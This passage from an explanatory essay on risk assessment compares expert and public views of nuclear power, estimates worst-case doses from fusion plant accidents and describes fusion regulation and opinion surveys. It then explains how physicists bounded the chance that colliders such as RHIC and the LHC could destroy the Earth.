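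The correlation of 0.92 also does not prove that the experts were right about nuclear power. Officials can count deaths in car crashes, but the figure for nuclear deaths came from calculations like the Reactor Safety Study's, which the Lewis panel had been unable to confirm. For nuclear power, the correlation therefore only shows that experts agreed with other experts. Even so, if the estimate of about 100 deaths a year had been ten times too low, reactors would have killed only one-fiftieth as many Americans as cars did. The experts' judgement that cars killed more people was therefore safe, even if their exact ranking is open to doubt.

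Training, financial interest and self-selection could all push experts' opinions in the same direction. People who think reactors are dangerous seldom become nuclear engineers, and nuclear engineers depend on the industry for their living. In 1993 Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported that life scientists saw more danger in nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and that university scientists saw more than those who worked for business. The physicists may have known more about waste containers and the biologists more about radiation's effects on tissue, so the survey doesn't show who was right. The Space Shuttle is a clearer example, because NASA's managers and engineers both had inside knowledge and the flight record was closer to the engineers' much higher estimate of the risk.

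Scientists also disagree about whether to accept nuclear power. In 2014 Pew asked members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society, whether the United States should build more nuclear plants. About 65 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent of the public.

### American opinion up to 2026

By 2025 the public had nearly caught up. Pew found that 59 per cent of Americans favoured more nuclear plants, up from 43 per cent in 2020. Polls since then have produced very different numbers, partly because they ask different questions:

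| Poll | Question | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2025 | Use of nuclear energy | 61% |
| Pew Research Center, April–May 2025 | More nuclear plants | 59% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | More emphasis on nuclear power | 46% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | A nuclear plant in your area | 45% |
| Bisconti, May 2026 | Use of nuclear energy | 77% |
| Bisconti, May 2026 | A small reactor added to a plant near you | 70% |

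Gallup found that 46 per cent of respondents wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest figure since it first asked in 2013. A quarter wanted less, and another quarter wanted no change.

Bisconti asked about the use of nuclear energy in nearly the same words as Gallup and found support 16 points higher. Opinion may have changed in the 14 months between the two polls. But her respondents came from an online panel, and her figures for and against add up to 100 per cent, with nobody undecided. Her report also recommends ways of persuading "fence-sitters", who are still the majority by her count, since only 30 per cent were strongly in favour and 5 per cent strongly against.

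She also found that 58 per cent thought most people in their community favoured nuclear energy, and she takes the gap between 58 and 77 as a sign of lingering stigma. But the two figures measure different things. If three-quarters of Americans favour nuclear energy, most communities have a majority in favour, and nearly everyone should have answered yes. On her figures, about four in ten people either misjudge their neighbours or live in one of the few communities without a majority in favour.

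Many people who support nuclear power don't want to live near a plant. The share of Americans who oppose one in their area fell from 63 per cent in 2001 to 53 per cent in 2026, but 34 per cent are still strongly opposed (Gallup, 2026). Fear of radiation can't be the only reason, since seven in ten Americans would also oppose an AI data centre in their area, according to Gallup's *Energy* page. Bisconti's figure of 70 per cent for a small reactor at the nearest nuclear plant doesn't contradict Gallup's result, because that plant may be hundreds of miles from a respondent's home.

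Rising support doesn't necessarily mean people think reactors have become safer. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, 40 per cent said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon and only 13 per cent said it was safe. Among opponents, safety was the most common reason, at 44 per cent. In Bisconti's survey, 44 per cent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else.

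Perceived risk has probably fallen somewhat as well. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey of 1,133 people by an environmental campaign group, reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. Learning more doesn't seem to be the reason. Bisconti's 2026 respondents felt less well informed about nuclear energy than respondents a year earlier, yet more of them favoured it.

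## Is the public right to see fusion as safer than fission?

In surveys, people tend to think better of fusion than of fission, though most say they know little about fusion. They are right that the worst accident at a fusion plant would be much smaller than Chernobyl. But the plant would still hold enough radioactive material to endanger the people living closest to it, and no fusion power station has yet operated.

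### Why a fusion machine can't melt down

A fission reactor holds enough fuel to run for a year or more, and its operators have to control the chain reaction. In a fusion machine, the hard part is keeping the reaction going. Deuterium and tritium fuse at 100 to 300 million degrees, and in the most developed designs magnets hold the hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. The chamber contains only about a gram of fuel at any time, according to *Are accidents as in Chernobyl and Fukushima possible in fusion power plants?*, from Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics (IPP).

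In a 2016 study for the German government, *Review of the safety concept for fusion reactor concepts*, Raeder, Weller and colleagues estimated that this fuel would last one or two minutes if the supply stopped. Most faults would end the reaction sooner. If a pipe leaks or part of the wall overheats, stray atoms enter the plasma and cool it within seconds. Too much fuel could briefly raise the power and damage the wall, but fusion has no chain reaction that could run away.

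Fusion doesn't produce the radioactive fragments whose heat can melt a fission core after shutdown, but its neutrons make the reactor's metal radioactive, and that metal gives off some heat. In one European design this heat starts at under 2 per cent of full power, compared with 6 or 7 per cent in a fission reactor, and it spreads through a large structure. Raeder and colleagues concluded that in a properly designed plant the heat could escape without pumps and nothing would melt. Raeder had already pointed out in *Fusion Reactor Safety* in 1998 that fusion's safety advantages depend on materials and design as well as physics.

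### What could get out

The main danger is tritium. Only about 2 per cent of the fuel in the chamber burns, so a plant has to recover and reuse the rest and holds far more tritium than the plasma does. ITER, a large experimental machine under construction in France, is expected to have up to 4 kg on site. American companies have told the NRC that their plants would hold the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 kg.

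Tritium gas does little harm because the body absorbs hardly any of it. When it combines with oxygen, it becomes tritiated water, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. Inhaling tritiated water gives about 10,000 times the dose of inhaling tritium gas with the same radioactivity. Safety analysts usually assume that all escaping tritium is in the form of tritiated water.

The radioactive dust from the walls is mostly tungsten in current designs, and ITER's safety case allows for up to 1,000 kg of it in the chamber. The activated steel is far more radioactive in total, but it is solid and would mostly stay where it is.

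Several sources of energy could break the barriers around this material. The magnets of a power plant would store about 200 gigajoules, as much as 50 tonnes of TNT, although they could not release it as quickly. ITER's analysts assumed that a magnet fault had torn holes of one square metre in both the plasma chamber and the vessel around it, and still calculated doses below any evacuation limit. Chemical energy is a problem mainly in water-cooled designs. Above 600°C, steam reacts with beryllium, a metal used in some designs, and can produce hydrogen that burns or explodes. Designers can avoid this by using helium as the coolant.

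### How large the dose could be

European researchers have calculated what would happen if a fusion plant lost all its cooling and nobody intervened for a long time. According to Raeder and colleagues, the most exposed person outside the plant would receive 1.16 mSv in one design and 18.1 mSv in another. In these calculations, at least one barrier stays intact and only about 1 per cent of the radioactive material escapes.

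Other calculations assume a much larger escape. In 1998 Raeder assumed that an accident could release at most 1 kg of tritium, and that all of it escaped at ground level. The dose 1 km away exceeded 100 mSv only in the worst weather, and only over less than one square kilometre. A 1995 study, which assumed that an earthquake or aircraft crash had destroyed the building, estimated a maximum dose of about 400 mSv from 1 kg, in a small area close to the plant.

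Newer work gives similar results. Raskob, Hasemann and colleagues, in *Dose to the population from unit releases of tritium and activation products*, calculated doses in 2026 for DEMO, the demonstration power plant that Europe plans to build after ITER. Lukacs and Williams (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the factors that influence the hazard potential*, did the same for a generic plant, using British emergency levels. Both pairs of figures below are for a person 1 km away in the worst weather for that kind of release:

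| Response | Dose that could prompt it | Tritium needed, released at ground level | Tritium needed, released from a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering (Lukacs and Williams) | 3 mSv | 9 g | 231 g |
| Sheltering (Raskob and colleagues) | 10 mSv | 25 g | 120 g |
| Evacuation (Lukacs and Williams) | 30 mSv | 88 g | 2,300 g |
| Evacuation (Raskob and colleagues) | 50 mSv | 120 g | 600 g |

The two studies give similar doses for a one-kilogram release at ground level, about 340 mSv and 400 mSv, close to the 1995 result. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 400 mSv means a 2 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. Their estimates for stack releases differ, partly because Raskob's team allowed for turbulence around the building, which drags the plume down. Lukacs and Williams stress that they are not predicting releases of this size.

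Nie, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into potential consequences of fusion hypothetical accident*, asked what would happen if several barriers failed together, as they did at Chernobyl and Fukushima. They concluded that a fusion accident could not reach level 7 on the INES scale, but that people close to the site might receive a "potentially lethal" dose. Both can be true because level 7 means widespread effects, and a narrow plume can be deadly near its source. By Lukacs and Williams's figures, releasing 1 kg of tritium would give someone 200 metres away nearly 5 sieverts. Received all at once, that dose kills about half of people who go untreated. But the body takes weeks to get rid of tritium, so the dose would arrive more slowly and do less damage.

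But a kilogram of tritium may not be the worst case. ITER's 4 kg would give four times the dose if it all escaped, though that is unlikely. Dust could matter even more. By Raskob and colleagues' figures, about 19 kg of tungsten dust would give the same dose at 1 km as a kilogram of tritium. Lukacs and Williams cite an estimate that DEMO could produce up to 689 kg of dust a year. Nobody knows how much of it would become airborne in an accident, or how often operators would clean it out. An upper limit based on tritium alone therefore assumes that most of the dust stays inside.

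Much smaller releases could contaminate food. Raskob and colleagues calculated that 0.043 g of tritiated water, which contains about a hundredth of a gram of tritium, could push leafy vegetables 1 km away over the recommended limit. One gram could do so up to 30 km away. Vegetables near the plant would stay over the limit for about two months at worst, whereas caesium from a fission accident can contaminate farmland for decades.

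### Comparing fusion with fission

Raeder and colleagues described fusion doses as several orders of magnitude lower than the dose near a fission reactor that had lost a large part of its core. But their figures, about 0.4 sieverts for fusion and "several Sieverts or more" for fission, show only that the fission dose is at least about ten times higher. The difference in the area affected is clearer. Nobody has calculated that a fusion accident would empty whole towns for years, as Fukushima did.

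The case for fusion also relies less on accident probabilities that nobody can confirm. Its advantage comes mostly from having a smaller amount of dangerous material that could escape, which engineers can measure before any accident. A smaller worst case addresses the fear of catastrophe behind nuclear power's high place in the 1979 risk rankings.

Nobody can yet check some of the probability estimates in fusion safety calculations. Raeder wrote in 1998 that no event expected more than once in 10 million years would break open the last barrier, but no operating record supports that figure. JET, an experimental machine in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power for about a second in the 1990s, while a commercial plant would have to produce 2,500 to 5,000 megawatts for months. Engineers therefore don't know how often a commercial plant's pipes would leak or how much tritium would soak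 into its walls. Raeder and colleagues add that most analyses cover faults that begin inside the plant, and that floods, earthquakes and aircraft crashes need more study. An earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, whose designers had thought carefully about failures inside the plant.

How tritium spreads through the air is easier to test. In 1987 scientists in Canada released about a hundredth of a gram of tritium gas over a field and measured it at distances of up to 400 metres. Lukacs and Williams's model reproduced the measurements well. But for ground-level releases in ordinary weather, it predicted doses about a tenth of those in ITER's safety report, and Lukacs and Williams could not tell which were more accurate. Raskob and colleagues acknowledge that their atmospheric models are out of date.

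Even if fusion never hurt anyone, replacing a fission reactor with a fusion plant would probably save less than half a life per terawatt-hour. Replacing a European coal plant with either would save about 24 lives per terawatt-hour.

### Licensing fusion as a radioactive material

American reactor rules deal largely with controlling a chain reaction and cooling a core, and a fusion machine has neither. In January 2023 the NRC's staff offered the commissioners a choice of applying the reactor rules to fusion, applying the rules for radioactive materials, or starting with the materials rules and later deciding which designs needed the stricter treatment. That April the commissioners chose the materials rules, which already cover equipment from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators. In July 2024 Congress supported the choice with the ADVANCE Act, which treats fusion machines as a kind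 of particle accelerator.

The NRC published the details on 26 February in a proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), and asked for comments by 27 May. A 2019 law gives it until 31 December 2027 to put fusion regulations in place. In the meantime, state regulators can license fusion machines under their existing materials rules, as they have done with laboratory equipment for more than 25 years.

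The proposal covers machines whose reaction stops by itself and whose structures don't need active cooling after shutdown. The NRC also expects a credible accident at such a machine to expose a person off site to less than 10 mSv. Applicants must assess whether the dose could be higher and, if it could, have an emergency plan for the public. If a future design looks much more dangerous, NRC staff must refer it to the commissioners.

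Materials rules seem a reasonable choice, since core damage frequency doesn't apply to a machine without a core. But a lot depends on which accidents the regulator considers credible. By Lukacs and Williams's figures, about 2 g of tritium released at ground level in the worst weather would give somebody 200 metres away a dose of 10 mSv. Two grams is less than half a per cent of the tritium American companies expect to have on site. Whether a plant needs an emergency plan may therefore depend on how far its fence is from the machine and how much of the tritium the applicant assumes would stay inside.

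Britain made a similar choice. Under the Energy Act 2023, a fusion plant does not need the nuclear site licence that a fission plant needs, and the Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators oversee it instead of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Its operator still has to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. Britain's emergency regulations use a lower dose than the American ones, defining a radiation emergency as an event likely to give a member of the public more than 1 mSv within a year. In the worst weather, a release of about 3 g of tritium could give someone 1 km away that dose, while it would take 25 to 30 g to reach the American figure.

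### What Europeans knew before they were asked

The largest study of attitudes to fusion is an online survey of 19,144 people in 21 European countries, conducted in November 2023 for EUROfusion, the consortium that runs Europe's fusion research. *Public Attitudes Towards Fusion Energy in Europe* (Oltra, Giacometti and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72 per cent of respondents knew little or nothing about fusion. When first asked about expanding it in their country, 32 per cent were in favour, 26 per cent against and 42 per cent undecided.

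Everyone then read a short description of fusion as a promising energy source that would produce no greenhouse gases and "very little radioactive waste". Half also rated seven consequences of developing it, such as its cost and its effect on the climate. The other half instead read one extra message, for example about jobs or innovation. When asked again, 53 per cent were in favour and 15 per cent against.

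Three fusion experts had reviewed the information, but none of the seven consequences was about accidents or escaping tritium. The text mentioned tritium only as a fuel, and safety came up mainly in a later passage where "critics" raised concerns and "scientists" believed fusion could be clean and safe. The survey therefore can't show how people would react to the doses engineers calculate. Among the half who read an extra message, only 34 per cent leaned towards thinking fusion safe for human health, while 18 per cent leaned towards thinking it dangerous. The questionnaire also asked everyone how safe each source of electricity was, including fission and fusion, but the 2024 report leaves out the answers.

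Support rose substantially, but it is hard to know why. No group answered the question twice without reading anything in between, so some people may have made up their minds during the survey. *Public acceptance of fusion energy in Europe* (Oltra, Giacometti et al., 2026) found that reading about the seven consequences made little difference. Of those who read about them, 55.4 per cent were in favour, compared with 51.6 per cent of the others. Existing opinions about ordinary nuclear power strongly predicted support for fusion, so people don't judge the two technologies separately.

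### Knowledge, or distance from the word "nuclear"?

Americans hold similar views. Gupta, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample and found that people of all ages and both parties saw fusion positively, though most said they knew little about it. They associated fusion with better images and feelings than fission. People who trusted fusion's future regulators and operators were much more likely to support it, and those who feared nuclear technology in general were less likely to. The University of Oklahoma, where the research was done, reported that misconceptions about fusion were common. An American survey described in AGCI's *August 2024 Research Review* (2024) found that 58 per cent would support building fusion reactors, while 48 per cent supported current fission technology.

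These surveys compare fission, which people know, with fusion, which hardly anyone has seen. Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026), in *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*, made a fairer comparison between fusion and new designs of fission reactor. In May 2025 they showed people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and Britain descriptions of imaginary power plants. They varied several features at once, such as the plant's distance from the person's home, who would govern it and the price of its electricity, so that they could estimate how much each feature changed people's support.

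Fusion projects did slightly better than fission projects on average. Cheap electricity mattered most, and people also preferred smaller plants farther from home. Only about 29 per cent said they understood the difference between fusion and fission, and 27 per cent hadn't known there was one. Those who said they understood the difference preferred fusion more strongly. Biten Butorac and colleagues take this as a sign that information campaigns help, but people who already like fusion may be more inclined to read about it.

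The researchers also tested the word "nuclear" by asking some people about "nuclear fusion" and others about "fusion". The difference in support was not statistically significant. The American experiment that hid the names of power sources did find a penalty for nuclear power, but it concerned fission, which is known for its accidents. The word alone is therefore unlikely to explain why fusion does better. Theseus (2026), a policy paper that draws on the same experiment, suggests that people see fusion as a new technology outside the old disputes, and still connect fission with its accidents and waste.

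If that is right, fusion is popular partly because it has never had a serious accident at a power station, but no fusion power stations exist. Gupta and colleagues warn that accidents, exaggerated promises or badly designed regulation could turn opinion against fusion. A leak of a few grams of tritium might not make anyone ill, but it could make farmers 30 km away throw out their lettuces, and people who had only heard that fusion was clean would have reason to feel misled.

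## How did physicists bound the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth?

Physicists bounded the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth partly from theory and partly from cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions all over the universe for billions of years. They could not measure the hazardous material, as engineers can when they calculate the worst dose a fusion plant's tritium could give the neighbours, because the objects that might destroy the Earth may not exist.

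### Strangelets, black holes and the vacuum

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might make a black hole. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start using the machine to smash gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that a black hole was not credible. He called strangelets "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he thought a disaster implausible. The press took up the question, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three colleagues for a report (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), the revised version of that report, considers three mechanisms by which the collider might cause a disaster.

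The quarks in ordinary matter are of two kinds, up and down. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, which are heavier. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged atomic nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might end up as a ball about 200 metres across with the mass of the whole planet.

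A collider could make a black hole only by squeezing enough energy into a small enough space. Jaffe and colleagues deliberately overestimated the squeezing at RHIC and still found gravity 10²² times too weak. But in 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings and others pointed out that gravity might be much stronger at very short distances if space has hidden extra dimensions. In that case the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva, might make a black hole every second.

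Physicists think that empty space has a structure and may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might cause vacuum decay, creating a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Five conditions for a strangelet disaster

Strangelets caused the most concern at RHIC. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, broke the scenario into five conditions, all of which would have to hold:

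1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Strangelets with a negative charge are stable too.
3. The collisions at RHIC can make one.
4. It survives the knocks that slow it to a stop in the surrounding material.
5. It then absorbs nuclei and keeps growing until it has consumed the Earth.

Theoretical arguments against stable strange matter are not decisive, though Jaffe and colleagues called it unlikely. Physicists have also searched ordinary matter for strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, and have found none. A strangelet there might resemble a nitrogen atom with seven times the normal mass.

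The case against a strangelet having a negative charge is stronger. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three have no net charge. Because strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which makes it positive. A positive strangelet would attract electrons and come to rest in the tunnel wall as an unusual kind of atom. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to make the strangelet fall apart.

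The physicists were most confident that RHIC couldn't make a dangerous strangelet. A strangelet would be cold and fragile, whereas the fireball in a gold collision is hotter than a trillion degrees, so they compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. They also put a number on it. In earlier experiments, each extra proton or neutron had made a clump of particles about 50 times rarer, and they assumed a further factor of 5 for each strange quark. A small negative strangelet might have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two particles, so 18 more are needed:

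(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of making one such strangelet. This risk estimate depends on a model of objects that nobody has seen. Ord and colleagues argue that, for estimates like this, the chance of a mistake in the model is far larger than the estimate itself.

If strangelets satisfied the first three conditions, Kent found it plausible that one would survive and grow, and Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that was sure to stop it. So physicists had reason to look for an argument that relied less on the theory of strange matter.

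### Counting nature's collisions

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei that cross space at close to the speed of light, and some carry far more energy than any collider can give a particle. Their collisions have caused no disaster, so physicists can use them to bound the risk from a collider, just as years without a meltdown bound a reactor's accident rate. If N collisions of a certain kind have happened in nature without a disaster, the chance of a disaster per collision can't be much above 1/N. A collider that makes n such collisions therefore has at most about an n/N chance of causing a disaster, and N is enormous for cosmic rays.

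Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the cosmic-ray argument to vacuum decay in 1983. By the updated count, iron nuclei have collided at RHIC's energy about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the past from which a bubble of decayed vacuum could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that they would trigger vacuum decay. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, but their collisions still give a limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

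For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, so cosmic rays hit iron in its soil directly. But there is an important difference between the Moon and a collider. RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal energy, so some of the products may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus that isn't moving, and the products fly onwards at high speed. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues cut their count by a factor of a million to allow for this:

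| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Number in 5 billion years | Number after the cut | Upper limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the older energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

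The lunar collisions most like RHIC's give no limit, because the Moon has had only as many effective collisions of that kind as RHIC would make in ten years. Jaffe and colleagues gave the first figure the most weight because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough to count. They had originally called weaker limits comfortable, but withdrew that description after Kent criticised it. Kent pointed out that even the revised limit of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

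The Moon's composition weakens the lunar limits. Only about 1 in 80 atoms in its soil is iron, on a cautious reading of the Apollo samples, and gold is too rare to give any limit. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that the lunar limits would vanish if strangelets emerged only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, but they called that assumption "bizarre". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, replied that the assumption is unnecessary, because the limits also vanish if a dangerous strangelet can form only when two very heavy nuclei collide.

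RHIC later produced evidence that supports using iron as a stand-in for gold. Physicists there collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass, and found that the same simple model fitted the mixture of particles from both copper and gold. According to Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the spread of speeds was also at least as broad as the lunar argument required. Neither result was available when Brookhaven decided to start the machine.

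### Strangelets in stars

Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Occasionally two heavy nuclei of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on, as in a collider, and the products move slowly. A strangelet made this way would drift until a collapsing gas cloud carried it into a new star. It would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova.

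Dar and colleagues calculated that a typical star would have a 10¹⁶ × p chance of containing a strangelet, where p is the chance that a single collision makes a slow one. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Galaxies have at most about one supernova every 200 years, and Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers would have noticed a new type of explosion half as common, or one every 400 years. This makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. Ten years of RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance of making a slow strangelet there is less than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

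This limit depends on the assumption that strangelets last for millions of years in space. Kent pointed out that a strangelet that lived between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth if RHIC produced it, yet decay in space before it reached a star. A strangelet might also become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas between stars, even if it would grow dangerously by absorbing heavier nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point about lifetimes but thought such a strangelet very contrived. That seems a fair judgement about physics, but the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ still holds only for strangelets that behave as Dar and colleagues assumed.

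The limit also weakens quickly at higher energies, because higher-energy cosmic rays are rarer. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller, which would raise the ten-year limit to roughly 1 in 1,000. They advised using more theory or better astronomical evidence for that machine. Ellis and colleagues used theory to argue that the LHC's fireball would be at least as hot as RHIC's and contain a lower density of protons and neutrons, so it would be even less likely to make a strangelet. They said the first thousand lead collisions would be enough for an initial test of the model behind that claim.

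Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted in 2005 that the Earth's survival could also be luck, since nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, because astronomers would live to see one explode. It doesn't help rule out vacuum decay, though, because a bubble travelling at the speed of light would arrive without warning.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

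CERN's first safety panel reported in 2003 that any black hole at the LHC would be harmless because it would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation, and that the smallest do so fastest. Nobody has observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that black holes radiate, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes evaporate was still an open question. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be really weird for them not to evaporate, but CERN now needed an argument that didn't depend on evaporation.

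Ellis and colleagues wrote the next report, in 2008. They estimated that about 250,000 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy hit the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced about 100,000 times as many collisions on the Earth as the LHC's whole programme would, and about a billion times as many on the Sun.

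A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast enough to leave the Earth unless something stopped it, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. If it had an electric charge, as most would, friction with matter would stop it inside the Earth in either case, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged black holes are not dangerous. A neutral black hole could pass through the whole planet and hit almost nothing, because atoms are nearly all empty space.

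Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist and a member of the new safety group, therefore worked out how long a stable, neutral black hole would take to harm the Earth. In a universe with seven or more dimensions, including time, it would take billions of years. With only five, it might take as little as 300,000 years. So they looked for stars dense enough to trap one. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, are less dense, and many also have strong fields. They found eight white dwarfs that were heavy enough, old enough and not too magnetic. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, some would have lodged in these stars and destroyed them long ago.

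A disaster would therefore require several unlikely things at once. Space would need extra dimensions of the right kind. The black holes would have to be neutral, not evaporate, and be unable to decay back into the particles that made them, which Ellis and colleagues say would break basic principles of quantum mechanics. The calculation about white dwarfs would also have to be wrong.

Johnson noticed that the claims grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called their work proof. He also complained that the 2008 report used the Earth's survival as reassurance, although Giddings and Mangano had said that the Earth might not trap every kind of black hole. This complaint is a little harsh, because the report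 explains the problem of speed a few pages later, though a reader who stopped at the figure of 100,000 would have missed the explanation.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied to Giddings and Mangano within weeks. Using a different theory of small black holes, he argued that one might release energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also suggested that black holes smaller than they had considered might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano answered that he had used a formula inconsistently, but by November 2009 they had not answered his point about size. The two physicists whose theory he had used co-wrote a 2009 paper arguing that the theory implied no danger. Plaga only wanted CERN to raise the energy in small steps, and never predicted a disaster.

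### The lawsuits

In August 2008 John Ellis, lead author of the safety report, told CERN staff about a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. He said the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working. Johnson objected that running it safely for a few weeks would prove nothing about a black hole that took years or centuries to grow.

By then opponents were suing in several countries:

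- A Swiss court dismissed a case because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits there.
- The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons.
- A German plaintiff tried to make her government use its CERN membership to block full-power running. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her, saying that a general distrust of physical laws was not enough.
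- In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court to make the US government, which had helped to pay for the LHC, prepare an environmental impact statement.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the Hawaiian case because the American contribution was too small for the environmental law to apply. She wrote, however, that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", and her judgment left the matter to politicians.

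Johnson gives several reasons a judge would want to avoid the physics. An American court can hear a request for an emergency injunction within ten days, and even physicists from other fields might struggle with Giddings and Mangano's paper. Every expert witness has a stake in the outcome, because each fears for either their career or the planet. Judges are also supposed to ask whether an expert's theory is testable, but the plaintiffs' theory could be conclusively confirmed only by the destruction of the Earth.

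Johnson found precedents for stopping an activity because it might kill people. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a railway against a coal company whose mining might have caused a landslide, holding that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also have stopped the trains, since they kill people too. Johnson's own proposal is more workable. He wants judges to examine how the scientists reached their conclusion, including whether the underlying theory is shaky, whether the work contains mistakes, and whether loyalty or money could have influenced it. For example, a judge who doesn't understand Hawking radiation could still notice that CERN had changed its main argument after five years.

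### Reviewers without a stake

CERN called its 2003 panel independent, but one of the six members worked at CERN. Most of the 2008 group were CERN staff, and their argument relied on a paper that one of them had co-written. The Scientific Policy Committee, the American Physical Society's particle division and Britain's Institute of Physics all endorsed the result. Johnson (2016) found in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that US agencies face almost no outside legal check on dangerous experiments they run themselves. Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. By contrast, Johnson writes, American regulators often act against a company's product when it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. He wants courts to review such experiments without deferring to the agency.

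Kent suggested that experts with no stake in an experiment should debate its risks, and that society should agree on an acceptable limit long before anyone builds the machine. Such experts are hard to find because nearly everyone who understands collider physics wants colliders to run. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who took RHIC's risks seriously, wrote in 2000 that most of his colleagues seemed more worried about public relations than about stating the facts objectively. Kent also suggested having one team argue that the experiment is safe while another looks for flaws in the argument, an approach he says is common in the study of large disasters. This avoids the need for outsiders, because insiders can be good critics if their reputation depends on finding a flaw.

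CERN has proposed a larger successor to the LHC that could collide protons at about seven times the LHC's energy, probably not before 2070. A cosmic ray needs about 50 times as much energy to match such a collision, and cosmic rays that energetic are several thousand times rarer. They have therefore produced only a few dozen LHC programmes' worth of these collisions on Earth, compared with 100,000 at the LHC's energy. The Sun has had several hundred thousand programmes' worth, but its survival doesn't rule out danger from neutral black holes, which it would not stop, so physicists would have to redo the white dwarf calculation for the new machine.

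## How small should the chance of a global catastrophe be, and can an argument prove it that small?

Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone built a dangerous machine, but few people had proposed one. The best-known limit dates from the Second World War, when physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Arthur Compton, who ran part of the American bomb project, reportedly set the limit at a chance of three in a million.

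### Would the air burn?

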